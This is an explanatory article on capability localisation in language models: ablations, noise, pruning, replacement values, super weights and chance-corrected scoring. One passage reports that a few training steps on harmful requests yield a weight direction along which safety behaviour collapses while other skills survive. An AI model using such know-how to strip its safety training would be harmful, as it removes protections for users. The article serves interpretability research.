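# Locating capabilities in neural network parameters by perturbing them and comparing tasks

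## What it means to say where a capability is stored

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting its next token, a word or piece of a word. The same model can add numbers, name the capital of Peru, write a short program and find a rhyme. Training produces all of these capabilities by adjusting one large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and ordinary training doesn't assign specific parameters to specific capabilities. To find out which parameters a capability depends on, researchers have borrowed a method from the study of the brain, in which they damage part of the network and compare what it can still do. Any deliberate change to the weights is a perturbation, and one that switches off a chosen part is an ablation or knockout. The results matter to anyone who wants to remove a dangerous capability from a model without damaging its other capabilities,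 or to reduce a model to the parts needed for one job.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block. Heads and blocks add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as a shared communication channel running through the model. Because later layers all read from this sum, damage to any head or block also changes what they receive.

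An attention head uses four weight matrices to move information between positions. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each available position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the head draws on that position. The value matrix determines what the head takes from there, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. For position *i*, the head's output is *W*<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> *W*<sub>V</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>, where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the vector at position *j* and the weights *a*<sub>ij</sub> are computed from the queries and keys.

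The MLP block processes each position separately. In many recent models it has three matrices. The gate and up matrices expand the position's vector into several thousand intermediate values, called neurons, and the down matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers often think of MLP blocks as storing facts and of attention as moving them between positions.

Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Models have far more neurons than heads. Li and Subramani's models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

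Engineers chose these divisions when they designed the architecture, and the trained network need not be organized the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the parameters as a single vector with no obvious decomposition into parts. It looks for sets of weights that the network uses together, with as few sets as possible used for any given input. Most studies use the engineers' divisions instead. A capability that looks scattered across heads could be compact under another division, so any claim about location is relative to the units the researcher chose.

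### What a task measures

Researchers measure a capability indirectly, by giving the model a benchmark task, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and recording the share it gets right. For instance, GSM8K contains school math word problems, MBPP contains exercises in writing short Python programs, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects.

Such a score always depends on more than the capability being tested. To do well on GSM8K, a model must also follow English prose, keep several steps in order and state its result in the expected form. A fall in the score doesn't show whether the model lost mathematical ability or one of these other skills. The test format matters too, since guessing alone gives a score of 25% on a test with four options and close to zero where the model must write out the answer. One safeguard is to measure the same capability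 with a second dataset. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems.

### How easily a task breaks, and what it relies on

Suppose a researcher adds a little random noise to every weight in a model, and its arithmetic score collapses while it can still recall capital cities. This experiment measures only fragility, meaning how fast one task's score falls compared with others under the same damage. It can't show whether arithmetic is stored in some delicate region, because it damaged all regions alike instead of comparing the effects of damaging different ones.

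A task can be fragile for reasons unrelated to where the capability is stored. The undamaged model may only slightly prefer the right answer, or the task may take many steps, each of which can go wrong. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found that short-answer tasks fail in nearly the same order under quite different kinds of random damage, which suggests that such reasons explain much of the difference in fragility between tasks.

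To get evidence about where a capability is stored, a researcher must damage different parts of the network and compare the results. Suppose damage to part A lowers the arithmetic score by 40 points and the capitals score by 10. If equally strong damage to part B causes the same losses, arithmetic is the more fragile task and the results don't distinguish A from B. If damage to B instead lowers arithmetic by 10 and capitals by 40, the loss depends on the combination of task and place, which statisticians call an interaction, and fragility alone cannot explain it.

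### Four claims about a part

When switching off part of a network makes it fail a task, a researcher may claim that the part is necessary for the task, is sufficient for it, is specific to it, or stores what the task needs. These claims are logically separate, and the literature contains cases where one is true and another is false.

A part is necessary if the task fails without it. Since removing any large enough piece of a network does harm, the claim needs a control. Li and Subramani work with circuits, sets of components that an automated method picks out as responsible for a task. They compare the removal of a circuit with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks:

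necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

At zero, the circuit mattered no more than an arbitrary piece of the network. Whether a part is necessary also depends on which other parts are intact. If two parts can each do the same job, neither is necessary by itself, although the pair is.

A part of the network is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce that behaviour when the rest is off. Bair and colleagues found small sets of heads whose removal badly damages a single capability, but performance was poor when they kept those heads and knocked out most of the others, so the heads were necessary but not sufficient. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searches for the smallest set of components that reproduces a single prediction. Eight components out of 46,080 could be enough. For some predictions, though, the search gathered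 489 components on average without producing the right token, so sufficiency does not depend only on how much of the network is kept. Even when eight components are enough, they reproduce only one token, while a capability has to cover thousands of different questions.

Researchers also use "sufficiency" in a weaker sense. In activation patching, a researcher records the values a part computes on one input (its activations), inserts them while the model processes another input, and checks whether the answer changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a successful patch identifies one way to control the behaviour, and that other pathways may work equally well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs an idealised case in which patching any one of several parts flips a decision but removing any one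 of them does not. The decision must shift by 1 to flip, and each removal shifts it by only one half.

Specificity is the degree to which damaging a part of the network harms one task and leaves others intact. Bair and colleagues found that a few heads in the earliest layers are necessary for arithmetic only because they are necessary for almost everything. To measure specificity, they remove one set of heads and compare the loss on the target task with the losses on unrelated tasks. Used alone, this comparison can mistake a fragile task, which is easily harmed by damage anywhere, for a localised one. Li and Subramani instead hold the task fixed and vary the damage. They take the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit and subtract the average it loses when they remove the circuits of other tasks. Fragility alone cannot produce this difference, though unequal amounts of damage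 still can.

The claim that a part stores the information is the strongest of the four, and none of the others implies it. For example, a library's only door is necessary for reading its books, but no books are stored in it. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer both to memorise random sequences and to search graphs, and report that removing any single type of module destroyed both abilities. The knockouts therefore could not show where either ability was stored, or distinguish modules that store information from modules that provide access to it.

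Even a part that passes several tests may not carry the information it seems to. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head that a Qwen model needs for adding and subtracting clock times. The head's activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring them after a knockout repaired most of the damage. Quirke then transplanted the activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the addition answer more likely, but a control transplant with no change of operation raised its likelihood slightly more, which suggests that the head was not passing on a clean instruction to add.

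### Lesions and dissociations

The reasoning behind these experiments comes from neuropsychology, which studies the mind through injuries to the brain. Recordings can show that a region is active during a task, but *Methods matter* explains that showing the region contributes to the task requires interfering with it and observing the effect on behaviour. If a lesion in one area impairs one function and leaves another intact, neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, or single dissociation. If a lesion elsewhere does the reverse, the two results together form a double dissociation.

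*Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) reviews a well-known human example from memory research. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire asked eight amnesic patients to read mirror-written words aloud over three days. The patients got faster and still had the skill 13 weeks later, but they were poor at recognising the words they had read. In 1984 Maryanne Martone and colleagues repeated the task with two groups of patients. Those with Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia caused by thiamine deficiency, learned to read mirrored words at a normal rate but did not recognise the words. Those with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, recognised the words but did not acquire the skill normally.

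The results from the Huntington's patients rule out the possibility that recognising words is simply more vulnerable than learning to read them backwards, so that almost any brain damage would impair recognition first. The results from the amnesic patients alone could not rule this out.

Researchers dispute how much further the inference goes. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that double dissociation classically assumes that the mind is made of modules, an assumption with many critics. One counterexample is a neural network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to map a word's spelling to its meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words and so made better use of the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Damage to those connections mainly hurt concrete words, while damage to the feed-forward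 connections mainly hurt abstract ones. The network showed this double dissociation even though it had no module for either kind of word. A double dissociation does support the more modest claim that two tasks depend on two parts to different degrees.

Networks are much easier to lesion than brains, because a researcher can damage any part by any amount and start again from an intact copy. But a lesioned network computes with internal states that never occurred in its training. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a lesion's effects as a stress test of the model, not as a description of the part's normal function. The study zeroed parts of single weight matrices and diagnosed the resulting text with a clinical checklist.

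### Two expectations

*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts that in the first half of the twentieth century, most brain scientists followed Karl Lashley, whose experiments suggested that memory depends more on how much cortex an injury destroys than on where the injury is. Opinion shifted toward memory having a location in the 1950s, when Brenda Milner began to study the patient HM. After an operation on his temporal lobes, HM could form no new conscious memories but could still learn motor skills.

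Language model researchers have a similar disagreement. Some expect a capability to be stored in a small set of parameters that could be removed without much harm to anything else. Bair and colleagues found that, in six models, a few attention heads matter greatly to mathematics, code, swearing or rhyming but little to general benchmarks, and they infer from this that the models are modular.

Others expect capabilities to be spread over parameters that many tasks share, since ordinary training doesn't reward keeping skills apart. There may also be pressure to mix them, because according to the superposition hypothesis, a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so each neuron must take part in several. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this on small networks that had learned two families of puzzles, each about whether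 certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover one family with a short retraining. Often the pruned network could recover some of the other family too. How entangled the two families were varied with the random seed, so the layout may depend on the individual trained network as much as on the task.

The size of the unit also matters. In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. By one of their two methods, performance on a task fell only 0.7 points more when its own circuit was removed than when another task's was. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied widely between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit,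 compared with 89% for heads and blocks.

If capabilities are stored in small, separable sets of parameters, equally strong damage to two such sets should produce a double dissociation. If they are spread over shared parameters, any damage heavy enough to destroy one task should also impair the others, roughly in order of their fragility. The shared order of failure that Wang and Bagci reported is consistent with the second possibility but doesn't rule out the first, because damage scattered over a whole network also affects any small set inside it.

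### The steps of a localisation study

A complete study would go through these steps in order:

1. Choose the damage: which parts to change, in what way and how strongly.
2. Score the tasks so that a loss on a multiple-choice test is comparable with a loss on a test that asks for a written answer.
3. Damage the network at random, to learn in which order the tasks fail anyway.
4. Search for parts whose removal hurts one task more than that order predicts, with random parts of equal size as a control.
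5. Sample many random changes to the weights and count how many improve each task, which shows how common helpful changes are near the trained model.
6. Test whether a part that matters holds the information itself or only supports its use.

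## Choosing how to damage the weights

A researcher damaging a model has to choose which weights to change, how to change them, and how strongly (the dose). The choice of weights matters most for locating a capability, because damaging the whole network measures only fragility.

### Damage to the whole network

Wang and Bagci used four kinds of random damage on eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every weight, with a standard deviation *r* times that of the weights in the same matrix. Random zeroing sets a share *p* of the weights in every matrix to zero. Neuron ablation silences a share *p* of the neurons in the MLP blocks by zeroing the columns of the down matrix that carry their values to the residual stream. Layer removal deletes *n* layers chosen at random, excluding the first and last.

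Adding noise, zeroing weights and removing layers affect the computation differently. Suppose a matrix *W* multiplies an input vector *x*. Adding independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation *σ* to each weight leaves each output the same on average but adds a random error with standard deviation *σ*‖*x*‖, so larger inputs produce larger errors. Zeroing a random share *p* of the weights also adds random error, and it shrinks the output to 1 − *p* of its original size on average. Removing a layer removes everything it would have added to the residual stream at every position in the text.

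Some researchers add noise of the same absolute size to every weight instead of scaling it to each matrix. If the weights in one matrix are typically about 0.01 and those in another about 0.05, noise of 0.005 is half a typical weight in the first and a tenth in the second. A task that relies on matrices with small weights could look fragile only because the noise is larger relative to those weights.

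The doses *r*, *p* and *n* have no common unit, so Wang and Bagci matched them by their effect on the model's average score, corrected for guessing. They measured this score on a separate set of calibration questions as they increased each dose, then used the doses at which it had fallen to eight fixed levels, from 0.95 to 0.08 of the intact model's score. Layers can only be removed whole, so for layer removal they tried every number of layers until the score fell below the lowest level.

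With doses matched like this, a researcher can find which tasks have lost most by the time the model has lost half its overall ability. This shows which tasks are most fragile, but not where in the network their capabilities are located. The same is true of layer removal when results are averaged over random draws, because averaging discards the information about which layers each run deleted. Removing one chosen layer at a time and keeping the results separate would be a knockout study.

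### Compression

Engineers also damage models on purpose, to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets weights to zero, and quantization rounds them to fewer bits. The usual methods run a sample of text through the model to find changes that do little harm:

- Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of the input it acts on. Within each row of a matrix, it zeroes the weights with the smallest products.
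- SparseGPT prunes a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error, using second derivatives to work out the adjustment.
- GPTQ also works column by column with error compensation, but it rounds weights instead of removing them.

The choice of which weights to remove greatly affects how much harm is done. Harm is often measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives each token of a text; lower is better. When Wang and Bagci used Wanda to remove half the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, its perplexity rose by 30%. Removing the smallest half without regard to their inputs raised it more than a hundredfold.

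The record of which weights compression removed does not by itself show which weights a capability depends on. Wang and Bagci applied all three methods to every layer, using 128 passages of web text as the sample, and the methods removed whatever mattered least for predicting those passages. If the model then fails at arithmetic, arithmetic may have relied on the missing weights, or it may have been close to failing before compression.

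### Knockouts and the replacement value

Knocking out chosen parts of a network can provide evidence about where a capability is located, while damaging the whole network can't. The experimenter must also decide what should replace the missing part's output, which isn't necessary when adding noise.

Setting an attention head's output to zero, the obvious choice, isn't neutral if the head never outputs zero in normal use, because every later layer then receives a signal it doesn't normally get. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary and describes two alternatives. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other text.

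Setting a model's internal values to zero can do far more damage than setting them to their averages. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that up to four values in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B are enormous, the largest about 10,000 times the median, and that they hardly change from text to text. When the researchers set these values to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, about the level of guessing. When they set the same values to their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values also did no harm.

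The massive values carry almost no information about the particular text, but act as constants that later layers depend on. A researcher might have mistaken them for the most important content in the network after trying only zeroing, or dismissed them as useless after trying only averaging.

Models also respond differently. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the massive values raised Mistral 7B's perplexity from 5 to 26,000,000, but raised the perplexity of Microsoft's Phi-4 only from 6.08 to 6.23. Replacing the values with their average harmed neither model. Owen and colleagues found no clear feature that distinguishes the models that collapse from those that don't.

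Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the problem by separating two kinds of harm. Replacing a part's value deletes the information it would have contributed about the current text. The replacement can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then process the text as if it were a different text, or the false value may conflict with what other parts computed and produce a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needed the part.

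To keep spoofing small, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = argmin<sub>*a*</sub> E[*L*(*M*<sub>A</sub>(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

Here *X* is a text from the task, *M*(*X*) is the intact model's prediction, *M*<sub>A</sub>(*X*, *a*) is the prediction with part A fixed at the value *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two predictions are. Every constant removes the same information about the text from what later layers receive, so if another constant does more damage than *a*\*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

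Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median head or block, the best constant caused 11% as much loss as zeroing and 33% as much as averaging. By their argument, nearly nine tenths of a typical part's apparent importance under zeroing came from spoofing.

The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of parts. For this task, they could build a closely matched replacement by running the same sentence with other names and copying the part's output from that run. The ranking from this method had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zeroing, 0.83 with the ranking from averages and 0.91 with the ranking from best constants. A researcher who zeroes parts to find the most important ones may therefore pick different parts from one who uses averages.

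Averages also have a weakness, because they remove only what varies across the reference texts. Suppose a head signals that the text is an arithmetic problem. An average over arithmetic problems still contains that signal, so the knockout won't show its importance. An average over general text would remove most of it.

The choice between zeroing parts of a model and replacing them with averages sometimes makes little difference. Li and Subramani zeroed their circuits, then repeated the experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions. The number of parts a task appears to need is more sensitive to this choice. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a model cut down to one task had to keep more parts to perform well when the researchers zeroed the others than when they replaced them with averages.

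No replacement value guarantees that the network stays in a normal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push internal states away from those the network produces by itself. In artificial examples, such a state can activate a pathway that normally plays no role, and the output can still match the researcher's prediction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls such a departure pernicious, and calls one that later layers ignore harmless. The two are difficult to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

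The main danger with knockouts is a false loss, where the task fails because later layers can't handle an unusual input, even though the missing part held nothing the task needed. Trying two replacement values is a quick way to check for this. If replacing the part's output with zero causes the loss but replacing it with its average does not, the part contributed at most a constant.

### Flat scores, then collapse

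Scores don't fall in proportion to the amount of noise added to a model's weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They treated all the weights as one vector *θ*, drew a random direction *δ* with an independent standard normal number for each weight, and tested the model at *θ* + *αδ* for increasing *α*. The noise therefore has the same standard deviation, *α*, for every weight, regardless of the weight's size.

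The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested basic ability with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, writing short programs with HumanEval, and safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

At small doses almost nothing happened. In Qwen2.5 7B, the MMLU score stayed at 0.76 and the GSM8K score at 0.84 up to *α* = 0.0015, and the safety score stayed at 1 up to 0.001. The HumanEval scores show what comes next:

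| Noise scale *α* | 0 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

About 70% of the fall happens between 0.004 and 0.0055. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin and found nearly the same curve in different random directions.

A basin's width measures how much perturbation a capability can tolerate, and it depends on the task and the model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for basic ability, while the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower. Basins tended to be wider for easier tasks and larger models. Qwen2.5 32B's basins were nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, and the 0.5B model had hardly any flat region.

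Chen and colleagues also used gradients to find the direction that raised the loss most, keeping the step the same length as for random noise. Along that direction, every capability they tested collapsed at the smallest step in all three models.

A large model can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still break under a much smaller change chosen to do harm, because its parameter space has so many dimensions. In a space with seven billion dimensions, a random step typically has only about one part in 80,000 of its length along any given direction, so random noise hardly tests a direction in which the model is extremely sensitive.

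Other directions affect some capabilities more than others. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B for ten steps on AdvBench, then moved its weights in the direction that training had changed them, again scaled to the length of the random steps. Safety collapsed quickly, but mathematics, coding and basic ability held up about as well as along a random direction. Such a direction can involve weights in every layer, so damage can be specific to one capability even when it is spread across the whole network.

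How sharp the edge of a basin looks depends on the scoring. Each generated answer counts as right or wrong, and the models always generated the most probable token, so a correct token can lose much of its probability without affecting the score until another token becomes more probable. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5 7B by likelihood instead, the curve was smooth. Performance was already getting worse inside the basin, but the benchmark score didn't reflect it.

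Chen and colleagues don't think this threshold explains everything. Inside the basin, the damaged model often worded its answers differently and still got them right, which they take as a sign of a deeper stability of meaning. The rewording does show that the damage changed the output. But the grade depended only on whether the final answer was right, which is itself a threshold. Either way, testing one mild level of damage isn't enough to compare two tasks, since both can look undamaged while one of them is about to fail.

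### Looking for the smallest fatal set

Instead of increasing random damage until a model fails, some researchers search for the fewest parts whose removal will break it. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, did so for 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their search has two stages:

1. They gave the model a passage of 30 tokens, added random noise to the vectors that represent those tokens, and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed. After 100 repetitions, they ranked the neurons by their average change.
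2. They zeroed the top neuron in the ranking, then the top two, then the top three, and stopped when perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

The search is greedy. It adds neurons in the order they are listed and never tries other combinations. A smaller fatal set could exist elsewhere in the ranking, so the number it gives is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

Even so, the sets were tiny. In the 72B version of Qwen2.5, removing just three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000. In Google's Gemma 7B, removing three neurons raised it from 10 to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The largest set, 45 neurons, was in Qwen2.5 32B, where perplexity rose only from 7 to 101, so the number of neurons doesn't consistently increase with model size.

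The effect of zeroing one neuron in a set depends on which others are also zeroed. In the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, but zeroing any three of them left it at 25 or below. Zeroing neurons one at a time would not have revealed that any of these four mattered.

In some models, zeroing a single weight is enough to cause collapse. Yu and colleagues discovered such weights in 2024 and named them super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five of the models, they zeroed one to six weights at positions published in the original study, and all five collapsed. For instance, OLMo 1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 61% to 27%.

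For the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down matrices, with no effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, perplexity was 11.96 before and after. The original study had looked for weights that cause spikes in the activations. Because the two groups differ in how the weights were found as well as in the models, the second group may still have super weights. But the results do show that size is a poor guide to finding them. The largest weights in Qwen2.5 1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo 1B (1.20 against 0.83), yet removing them did no harm.

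At least one of those five models does have a weak spot. When Qin and colleagues zeroed 11 neurons in the same version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, its perplexity rose from 12 to 401.

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) scores each weight *θ*<sub>i</sub> by −*θ*<sub>i</sub> · ∂*ℓ*/∂*θ*<sub>i</sub>, where *ℓ* is the model's loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and −*θ*<sub>i</sub> is the change that would set the weight to zero, so their product estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed.

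In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in two million, brought results close to zero on most of the four benchmarks, which covered code, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did less harm. The score is only a rough estimate for removals this drastic. The formula predicts that zeroing the weights with the most negative scores would lower the loss, but doing so also severely damaged the models.

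### What such a count depends on

Four of these studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qin and colleagues in its chat version. Put side by side, their results show how little a count means by itself:

| Study | Parts set to zero | How the researchers found them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and colleagues | A few massive activations | Extreme size of the activation | Perplexity from 7.3 to 18,441 |
| Qin and colleagues | 4 neurons | Sensitivity to noise in the input | Perplexity from 13.5 to 386,563 |
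| Datta and colleagues | About 1,500 weights | Weight times gradient | Scores near zero on most benchmarks |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 2 weights | Largest size | Perplexity unchanged at 9.5 |

The search rule accounts for part of the spread. Qin and colleagues found that removing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size or by gradient did far less damage than removing the handful from their own ranking. Methods for finding circuits also disagree. Li and Subramani used two methods to find the circuit for each task and measured overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

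The choice of unit also matters, and "neuron" has no fixed meaning. Li and Subramani count at most 350,208 MLP neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, while the proportions that Qin and colleagues report imply about 125 million neurons in the same model. Four neurons are therefore a far smaller fraction of the second total. Neither figure converts directly into a number of weights, because removing one neuron cancels the effect of thousands of weights.

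The number of neurons needed to make a model collapse can also depend on how large a rise in perplexity counts as a collapse. Qin and colleagues found that a tenfold rise took 45 neurons in Qwen2.5 32B. When they required a hundredfold rise, the search passed 1,000 neurons without reaching it. For a 70B model from DeepSeek, three neurons were enough at any threshold from tenfold to a thousandfold, but a ten-billionfold rise took 215. Gemma 7B needed three neurons at every threshold.

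### A bottleneck every task shares

Qin and colleagues removed one of these small sets of neurons from each of three models with about 70 billion parameters. All three models then scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, code and following instructions. They conclude that the neurons control core language processing.

A model that had lost only its knowledge would be unlikely to score zero. On the GPQA benchmark, each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. But the damaged models printed endless backslashes or garbled characters, and the graders rejected incoherent output. The score for code recorded only whether the output contained something that looked like code. The zeros show that the models could no longer write an answer, but not whether they had lost the knowledge behind it.

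A model may keep much of its ability to choose correct answers even when damage greatly raises its perplexity. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo 7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. For those questions, the model only had to rate the given options, without writing anything.

The effects of partial damage also suggest that the critical neurons don't store knowledge. In Llama 3.3 70B, halving the activations of all seven raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Reversing their sign raised it to 26, while setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. If the activations encoded facts, one would expect reversing them to do at least as much harm as zeroing them. The pattern looks more like that of the massive activations, where later layers depend on a large value being present.

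Qin and colleagues say these neurons aren't merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the collapse could still come from removing a large constant that the neurons supply. Setting the neurons to their average values, as Sun and colleagues did with the massive activations, would test this more directly.

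Training experiments give another reason not to assume that the weights whose removal does the most damage are the ones that store a capability. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of these "super-weight" positions in OLMo 1B on ARC-Easy and froze everything else. Accuracy fell from 61% to 26%. When they instead trained 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran this control only once.

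Qin and colleagues found most of these bottleneck neurons at the output of the MLP blocks, in the first and last few layers. But these neurons, like the attention heads that nearly every task relies on, are not specific to any one capability. Before attributing a capability to a part, a researcher can remove that part and measure perplexity on ordinary text. If perplexity rises a thousandfold, a lower arithmetic score is not evidence that the part is specific to arithmetic.

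## Scoring tasks so that their losses can be compared

Researchers who damage a model and compare the raw drops in its benchmark scores can rank the tasks wrongly, because benchmarks differ in the score a model can get by guessing and in how much it has to write.

### Correcting for guessing

A chance-corrected score deals with the guessing:

*c* = (*a* − *k*) / (*a*<sub>0</sub> − *k*)

Here *a* is the accuracy of the damaged model, *a*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy of the intact model, and *k* is the accuracy expected from guessing. The score is 1 if the damage left accuracy unchanged and 0 if it reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

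Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 50% on a four-option multiple-choice task and from 60% to 40% on a task with written answers. Both drop by 20 points, but guessing earns 25% on the multiple-choice task, so only 45 of its original 70 points were above chance. Losing 20 of those 45 points is a 44% loss, while losing 20 of 60 on the written task is a 33% loss, so the multiple-choice task is more fragile.

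Many evaluations skip this step. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares ways of rounding the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and summarizes each version with a plain average of five raw scores. A ruined model scores about zero on one of the five tests, GSM8K, but about 25% on another, MMLU.

Other researchers report retention, *a*/*a*<sub>0</sub>, which has the same problem. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and reported how much of each score remained. One version of Qwen2.5 7B retained 48.8% of its score on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, but its accuracy was 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A version of Llama 3.1 8B retained 35.6% of its score on MMLU, with an accuracy of 24.2%. On WinoGrande,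 which has two options per question, the intact Llama model scored 74%, so guessing would count as 68% retention.

Uncorrected scores can also make it look as if two tasks depend on different parts of the network when they don't. Take these invented accuracies:

| | Four-option task | Written task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70% | 60% |
| Part A damaged | 25% | 0% |
| Part B damaged | 55% | 40% |

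Damage to A lowers the written task's score by 15 points more than the four-option task's, while damage to B lowers it by only 5 points more. This interaction between task and place disappears after correction, because damage to A destroyed both abilities and damage to B removed a third of each. Without the correction, a researcher might conclude that the written task depends especially on A.

The correction becomes unreliable when the intact model scores close to chance. A model that scores 30% on a four-option test is only five points above chance, so a random drop of two points would look like a 40% loss. Wang and Bagci therefore used a task only if the intact model scored at least 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, which means an accuracy of at least 55% with four options and 70% with two.

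### The same questions in four formats

To separate the effect of a task from the effect of how the model must answer it, Wang and Bagci asked each of 16 tasks in four formats. They generated six of the tasks themselves, including sums, capital cities and copying a nonsense word, and took the other ten from published benchmarks. The formats differ only in what the model has to produce:

- **Choosing:** the model writes nothing. The researchers compute the probability it gives to each candidate answer and take the highest.
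- **Bare answer:** the model writes the answer and nothing else.
- **JSON:** the model writes the answer inside a short template in JSON, a standard format for structured data.
- **Twice:** the model writes the answer two times, with a comma between.

In the JSON and twice formats, an answer counted as correct only if the template was exactly right too.

They then fitted *c* ≈ exp(−*nh*) to the corrected scores, where *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and *n* is the fragility of one task in one format. Compared with choosing an answer, the median fragility under random damage was 1.5 times as high for bare answers, 2.5 times as high for JSON and 8 times as high for writing the answer twice. Under pruning and quantization, the ratios were 1.4, 2.1 and 6.5.

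By this formula, damage that leaves 80% of the corrected score when the model answers by multiple choice would leave 72% when it writes a bare answer to the same questions, 57% when it answers in JSON and 17% when it writes the answer twice. A study that tests knowledge by multiple choice and arithmetic in a strict template could therefore make arithmetic look far more fragile than knowledge, even if the two abilities were equally robust.

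Choosing an answer from a list is easier for a damaged model than writing one, because the right answer only has to be more probable than a few alternatives. When the model writes the answer, the right token at each step must be more probable than every other token in its vocabulary.

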